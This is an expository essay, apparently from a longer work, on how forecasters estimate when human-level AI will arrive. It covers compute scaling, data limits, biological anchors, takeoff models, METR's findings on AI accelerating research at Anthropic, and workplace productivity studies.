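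### Sudden jumps in ability

Jason Wei and colleagues named such surprises in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If abilities really appear without warning, human-level AI could arrive sooner than any trend suggests. Some essential ability might also never appear.

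Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases appeared under one of two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, the improvement was gradual.

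For example, suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*³⁰, by the formula from LeCun's argument about compounding errors. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token.

| Training compute | One token right | All 30 tokens right |
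|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 69% |

On a test of 200 questions, the two smallest models would probably get nothing right, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly between the third and fifth. Taking logarithms removes this apparent jump, because log(*p*³⁰) is 30 times log(*p*). This may be one reason OpenAI's HumanEval predictions, which used the logarithm of the pass rate, were so accurate.

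Schaeffer's argument explains much of why abilities appeared to emerge suddenly, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. People need programs that run, and a program that is 90% right may be useless. To predict when a model will write a working program, a forecaster has to find a partial score that improves smoothly, measure it on models that still fail, and know how many steps in a row have to be right. Nobody had such a score for running a business or choosing a research topic. Partial credit also doesn't explain why models got worse at Hindsight Neglect before they got better.

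### The case for early arrival

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought forecasters did not need a theory of abilities. In *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He used Epoch AI's estimates to count orders of magnitude in training compute, and compared them with a rough impression of how capable each model was.

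| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Elementary school pupil |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | Smart high-school student |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, physical compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000. Aschenbrenner added one or two orders of magnitude for better algorithms, which let a developer get the same result with less compute, and called the total "effective compute". He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold again in the four years after GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a high-school student, and thought the next increase could produce a model as capable as an expert with a doctorate. He expected unhobbling to then make that model able to work as a co-worker.

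His trend rates give a smaller increase, 10,000-fold in four years, because he estimated that compute and algorithms would each contribute half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year. Reaching 100,000-fold would require compute to grow faster than its trend, which he thought plausible because of the investments under way.

Aschenbrenner could also point to skeptics who had been wrong. When MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" said that enlarging budgets and models alone would be impractical, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The best score reached 50% within about a year and was above 90% by 2024. But the paper was partly right about the need for new methods, because Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, relied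 on more than greater size. Google had given PaLM extra training on scientific and mathematical text and combined chains of thought with majority voting.

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had made a related forecast in June 2023 in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, extrapolating from scaling laws, the supply of compute and data, benchmark trends and the speed at which models run. He expected the language model of 2030 to be superhuman at some tasks, probably including programming, hacking and mathematics. He noted that a company with enough computers to train a model can run many copies of it. He estimated that 1.8 million copies, each working at five times human speed, could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Such a system could have enormous effects even if it were worse than people at many things.

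### Money, chips and algorithms

Aschenbrenner's growth rates were reasonable estimates of past trends, but growth in compute depended on growth in spending. By his account, Moore's law (the long-running improvement in chips) had delivered only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best. If chips improved at that rate, spending would have to more than double every year for compute to triple. He thought a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars was very likely by the end of 2027 and one costing $100 billion was plausible. Three more years of such growth could take the cost past $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner accepted that growth would have to slow after this decade. His argument therefore supports either an early arrival of human-level AI or much slower progress toward it afterward.

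Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given score fell by about a factor of three each year from 2012 to 2021, and Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so Aschenbrenner also looked at prices. At its release, GPT-4 cost users about as much as GPT-3 had, although it was far better. But prices are weak evidence about training, because they also depend on profit margins and on how cheaply a company can run its models.

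Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model design improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, compared with 1,000-fold at Aschenbrenner's rate.

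However, their largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and results at that scale may understate the gains in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as runs get larger. In his made-up example, a new design is worth a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. This effect could bring the estimate closer to Aschenbrenner's, but it would also mean that some algorithmic gains, which Aschenbrenner counted as a separate source of progress from compute, depend on compute continuing to grow.

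### Limits of data and power

Aschenbrenner took the shortage of text seriously. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the main public crawl of the web contains only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, but the benefit is almost gone after 16 passes. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers might exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

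Under Hoffmann's rule, the text a model needs rises with the square root of its training compute. A run with 100 times the compute of Llama 3's largest version, which used somewhat more than GPT-4, would need 10 times the text, or about 150 trillion tokens. A run with 1,000 times the compute would need about 470 trillion, more than the whole stock of text. So there was enough text for the growth in physical compute that Aschenbrenner thought very likely by 2027, but not for much more. He expected developers to get around the shortage with synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He compared training to skimming a math textbook at great speed, whereas a student stops to think and works through the problems.

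Electricity was a more distant limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the supply of power and chips would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster of 2030 would use 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production. Such a cluster would be very hard to build, but neither power nor data ruled out several more years of growth.

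### From a trend line to human level

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not show how much AI's abilities would improve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say whether a ten-point gain on a benchmark always reflects the same improvement, or whether a tenfold increase in compute always produces the same improvement. The difference in ability between a preschooler and a high schooler has no unit, so there was no way to check whether the next 100,000-fold increase in effective compute would produce an equally large jump.

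Aschenbrenner called the comparison with schoolchildren highly imperfect. GPT-4's abilities were unlike a typical high-school student's, since it beat most law graduates on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam but failed at tasks on the web that most people can do. People who thought AI needed new ideas could accept all his compute figures and still doubt that more compute would fix those failures.

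### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It scored 137.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 11 points above GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored only seven points above GPT-3.5, so scaling had not stopped working, although GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods. Many people were disappointed anyway, because the reasoning model o1 had scored 142.3 two months earlier.

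Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how little of o1's lead came from better prediction of text. In November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's. Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index:

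| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and 2025 likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores come from different test configurations, which could account for a few points but probably not 22.

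Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was only slightly better at predicting text. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The true improvement in prediction may have been larger, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which may have inflated the newer models' losses.

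Aschenbrenner treated growth in base models as the dependable part of his forecast and unhobbling as a bonus. At OpenAI, unhobbling produced most of the gains. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several companies had completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than before, but there had been no very large jump.

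### A faster trend on the index

The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending a straight line through the scores that spring would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. A separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast, fit the data best. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML. It allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for, but there was also little early data for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration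 mostly cover programming and mathematics, so it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

A single trend for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* showed that the speedup of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that the pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. Both companies may have made the same one-time switch to large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, which would be a poor reason to expect the pace to keep doubling.

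### Pretraining speeds up again

Language models' next-token prediction began to improve quickly again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by 0.022 a year until February and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Improvement on measures of ability did not speed up nearly as much. One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster improvement is partly catching up and should not last.

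A small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct next token, and 0.76 to 47%. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking helped too, but nobody in 2023 could have predicted new theorems from a loss of 0.76. The mathematics arrived well before Steinhardt's date of 2030.

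Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't know what they will be. The date is also uncertain, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and nearly three years at the earlier rate.

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there notes that the largest Claude models may have used more. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a leading model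 would have used about 30 times GPT-4's compute by the spring of 2026.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and figures for training compute leave those experiments out. Kaplan also reports that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Forecasters who relied on such estimates would have mistaken gains from better methods for gains from hardware.

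## Models that estimate when human-level ability arrives

To turn growth in compute into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute human-level AI would take. Forecasters in 2023 had three main models for estimating this. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model based its estimates on brains and evolution, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach used scaling laws. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. People who accepted this general approach could still forecast dates decades apart.

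### From a compute requirement to a date

The core calculation is short:

years to arrival = log₁₀(R / C) / g

*R* is the training compute required, *C* is the compute of the largest run so far, and *g* is how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows each year. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so forecasters have to state *R* for the algorithms of a particular year, often 2020.

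Suppose *C* was 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2023, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by about five to account for better algorithms since 2020. The table uses two requirements that Davidson tried in his model.

| Growth in effective compute | If AI needs 10³¹ FLOP | If AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 5 years (2028) | 10 years (2033) |
| Threefold a year | 10 years (2033) | 21 years (2044) |
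| Tenfold a year for five years, then twofold | 5 years (2028) | 22 years (2044) |

If growth holds steady at tenfold a year, estimates of the requirement that differ by a factor of 100,000 give dates only five years apart. The last row is more realistic, because the boom in spending can't last.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report starts from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 32, so learning to be an adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. A developer with that much compute could in principle repeat evolution's search for intelligence.

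Cotra put most of her probability between these extremes, on neural networks that do roughly as much computation per second as a brain. Their requirement is

training compute = operations per second × number of examples × seconds per example

The last factor is the horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback within a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. With long horizons, the compute requirement reached about 10³⁸ FLOP.

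Cotra then forecast chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate the year each requirement would become affordable. In 2020 her median for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In a dialogue that Oliver Habryka published in *AI Timelines*, she later said the biggest change was that she had come to see language models trained on short tasks, plus some further engineering, as the default route to transformative AI instead of one possibility among several.

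Horizon length matters so much because it multiplies the other factors in the estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested training on 100 trillion short examples and then on 100 million that each last a million seconds, or about 12 days. If a short example lasts one second, both sets contain the same amount of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute. If all 100 trillion examples lasted 12 days, training would take a million times as much compute as the short examples alone.

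Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that one can't infer much from the brain's computation about a machine that uses different algorithms. For example, training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute of a human lifetime, and it still couldn't do most people's jobs. Cotra had given the lifetime estimate little weight for this kind of reason, but the larger estimates also depend on guesses about how efficiently machines learn.

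Cotra replied that forecasters who reasoned from compute had done better than those who waited for a deep insight. Her example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted machines comparable to the human brain by about 2010. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI was less impressed by Moravec's forecast, because if such machines arrived in 2037, close to Cotra's median at the time, Moravec would have underestimated the wait by a factor of about two.

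Erdil had also once thought the evolution estimate was a solid upper limit. Then he noticed that people could only observe a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, even if this took extraordinary luck, so a typical repeat of evolution might need far more compute. He later worked out that the correction made little difference, but having overlooked it made him less confident in such arguments.

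### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much compute a model would need to copy human behavior so well that a trained expert couldn't tell the difference over a long stretch of work. Their approach doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. A model that could write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a good scientist's could presumably do much of that scientist's job.

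The method uses the reducible error in a scaling law. For an ideal judge who knows exactly how people and the model write, this error is the average evidence per token about which of them wrote a text. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore roughly

tokens needed = ln(odds) / reducible error

To reach odds of nine to one, the judge needs about 2.2 units of evidence (ln 9). That takes 22 tokens if the reducible error is 0.1 and 2,200 if it is 0.001. Human judges are much slower than this ideal, so the method also needs an estimate of how much slower.

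The estimate depends heavily on these inputs. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, halving the reducible error takes about a hundred times the compute, so a model that has to fool the judge for twice as long needs about a hundred times the compute. The method's weakest point is that nobody had measured how long a model must keep up the imitation before it can replace a worker.

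Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as an upper bound, since a machine might do a job well without imitating a person perfectly. OpenAI's later model o3 supports this reading. It was much more capable than GPT-4o, though its prediction error was almost the same, so a forecaster watching for a drop in error would have missed the improvement.

To estimate dates, Epoch AI combined the bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. It concluded that if these trends continued, they would probably lead within several decades to AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth. It also warned that the model's output was not its authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%.

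### Davidson's model of takeoff

In January 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to cover the period in which AI gradually takes over work. He defined AGI as AI that can profitably do any cognitive task as well as a human professional, after less than a year of setup work. His median estimate of the compute required was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less.

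Cotra had assumed steady growth in hardware and algorithms. In Davidson's model, growth depends on how much money and labor go into research, and each advance makes the next harder to find. As AI becomes more valuable, investors spend more on it, and effective compute grows faster. AI then takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research, which adds to the labor that drives further progress.

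Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Davidson's central prediction was about three years, which implies growth of roughly twentyfold a year. Davidson put a 40% chance on it taking more than five years. He thought vastly superhuman AI would probably follow within a year of AGI, because so many AIs could work on the research.

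Surprisingly, shortening the model's transition from 20% to 100% of tasks by two years delays AGI by about three years if the requirement for AGI stays fixed. With a shorter transition, AI that can help much with research arrives later, so people have to do more of the earlier work themselves.

The model's weakest assumption is that a single scale of difficulty covers the range from AI doing 20% of tasks to AI doing all of them. Davidson pointed out that AI has large advantages at work with plentiful data or answers that are easy to check, and may lag far behind people at other work. Even among language benchmarks, he expected models to solve some with 10,000 times less compute than others. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so AI could take much longer to learn the last tasks than a smooth curve implies.

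A broader objection is that progress also needs data, experiments, ideas and patient engineering. Davidson replied that AI able to do 90% of cognitive work would attract huge investment and speed up research on the remaining 10%. Epoch AI defended its emphasis on compute by arguing that useful compute had been the most important factor in AI progress. Even Kokotajlo, who expected AGI soon, thought the main limit in the next five years might be tedious engineering and AI companies' lack of conviction.

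### Three forecasters who shared a framework

Forecasters who took the same models seriously could still disagree widely about timelines. In a dialogue that Habryka published in November 2023, he asked Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

Kokotajlo and Cotra mainly disagreed about how much compute and engineering were still needed. Kokotajlo's estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower because he no longer trusted comparisons with the brain and thought a little training on long tasks would be enough. Cotra thought models still learned new skills poorly from a prompt and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She considered both problems solvable but doubted that developers would solve them within four years. She was also surprised that products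 took until 2023 to become as impressive as she had imagined they would be in 2021.

Much of their disagreement was also about whether AI able to do the remote jobs would arrive before the spending boom ended. Cotra gave a 25% chance that it would arrive within three or four years, by which time she expected a training run to cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, developers would need new chip factories and data centers, and growth would slow. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the AI would arrive before then. As in the last row of the table, a moderate difference in the estimated requirement led to a much larger difference in the estimated date.

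They also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil thought forecasters should multiply their estimates, while Kokotajlo thought they should add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a plan step by step, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of a chip performance trend to allow for surprises. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, but had already moved his median to 2027 because things take longer than he expects.

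Erdil's main disagreement was about the framework. He thought there was a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would roughly have agreed with Cotra's dates. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a very long wait. He gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years. His median was later largely because he doubted the model, and only partly because he used different inputs.

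One reason the model might fail was that AI could be poor at transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something quite different. Humans, for example, can run companies with brains that evolved for life on the savannah. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to generalize that well within a few years. Erdil thought this would keep AI from replacing people across the economy. Cotra thought developers could avoid the problem by training AI directly for AI research. Such an AI might be good at research in the way a grizzly bear is superb at catching salmon, because it has the right instincts.

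Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario of rapid progress, and each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed it to a given stage.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Late 2025: millions use an AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

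Erdil jumped to 95% because he took the last stage to mean that AI runs the whole company. If AI automated research but couldn't do the company's other work, he might barely change his mind.

Events have moved faster than Erdil expected. In his median scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025. In the same scenario, a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year in ten years. A reviewer of the dialogue calculated in early 2025 that OpenAI was on course for about $30 billion in 2026, and its sales have since passed that rate.

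Erdil also said he would have moved substantially toward Cotra's dates if an AI trained on some kinds of video game became decent at a completely different kind after about an hour of play. GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games comes close, since it had to discover each game's rules and goal. But those games are far simpler than the shooter Erdil was asked about, and outsiders don't know which similar games Astra was trained on.

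Kokotajlo's scenario was too fast, since it ended in superintelligence by the autumn of 2026. Cotra moved toward his view in early 2025, after agents improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks lasting a few hours.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In 2023, AI's effect on AI research was small enough that Davidson's feedback loop was mostly theoretical. METR was able to examine this effect much more closely in 2026, when Anthropic gave a small team access to its internal data for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

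METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

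Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's grounds for crediting AI with the speedup.

The published numbers also depend on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses of the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer.

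A competing explanation is that Anthropic merely made the one-time switch to large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI were the main cause of the speedup in late 2025. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that AI was the main cause is much weaker.

If AI was the cause, it must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally:

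speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, researchers would need four to nine times as much labor to go two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. The staff's figure may also be too high, since people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

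A more direct approach gives a lower minimum. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

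These results also suggest that Davidson's estimate of the training compute required was too high, at least for AI research. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to one trained with about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median estimate for AI that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks was 10³² FLOP, over a thousand times more. But he expected AI research to be automated before most other work, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

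### A forecast for 2027 and the case for caution

METR's assessment changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already brought their dates closer in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

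In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

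They converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Their own model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the speedup, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

These methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on the same recent speedup at Anthropic or on the company's own figures. If that speedup is partly a one-time gain, their dates will all be too early. The February date is especially unreliable because it comes from a model that had just made a large error, and only from the few runs that happened to match.

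Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Suppose AI does all the research and, with a fixed supply of compute, doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in a year. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, an unlimited number would fit into five years, barring physical limits. If each takes 25% longer, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

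To judge which is more likely, Davidson splits the loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labor, labor adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's results show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the third slightly stronger.

Compute could become the limit in the second stage, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Davidson argues that doubling the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest versions of this objection. But experiments may become the bottleneck later, when labor is more plentiful, and some better algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs. METR foresaw no bottleneck over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of that too.

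Davidson concludes that the evidence "still could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

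## Evidence from workplaces and economic history

Cotra and Davidson tried to estimate when AI could do most human work. Other researchers studied people who already used language models at work, or how long earlier technologies took to change the economy. Much of this evidence suggests slow change, but some economic models predict faster growth than any in history.

### Three studies of people working with AI

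For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online and gave them writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases and short reports. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. It cut their average time by 40%, raised the graded quality of their work by 18%, and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers. Two weeks later, the group with access was twice as likely as the other group to report using ChatGPT in their real jobs.

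Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company, where an AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less-skilled agents benefited most and the best agents hardly at all. The assistant seems to have passed on the methods of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. It may even hinder them, since a later field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found signs that AI disrupted the work of top performers.

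The third study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4 itself. It randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On one assignment, developing a new product and planning its launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. The Decoder reports that the weaker consultants improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%.

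Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed a second assignment that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with details from interviews to advise a company. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. According to MIT Sloan, even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks were beyond the model. Because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 was likely to fail, these figures can't show how often using AI leads consultants to wrong answers in ordinary work.

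### From helping workers to replacing them

If support agents resolve 14% more issues per hour, a company needs about 12% fewer hours to resolve the same number of issues. It could then employ fewer people even though the AI can't do anyone's whole job. The remaining work may be of a kind the AI can't do at all, so the 12% doesn't measure how close it is to replacing an agent.

The effect on a whole job also depends on how much of the week a task takes. Someone who spends a quarter of the week writing and saves 40% of that time gains only 10% of the week. In all three studies, people still decided what to use and were responsible for the result. The consultants' second assignment is the best evidence of why that mattered in 2023, because it showed that GPT-4 could lead even capable people to a wrong answer.

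The larger gains for weaker workers are harder to interpret. They may mean that AI makes inexperienced people more valuable, or that it already does much of what those people were hired to do. The studies measured output with a person in charge, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### The case for slow transformation

In June 2023 Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, collected the arguments for slow change in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They began by noting that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy had never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. They thought it should take strong evidence to convince anyone that AI would be different.

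Their main argument is that the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from those it can. They imagined an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and leaves construction unchanged, the economy may only double in size, because nobody can live in an essay. A simple version of the calculation is

output multiple = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

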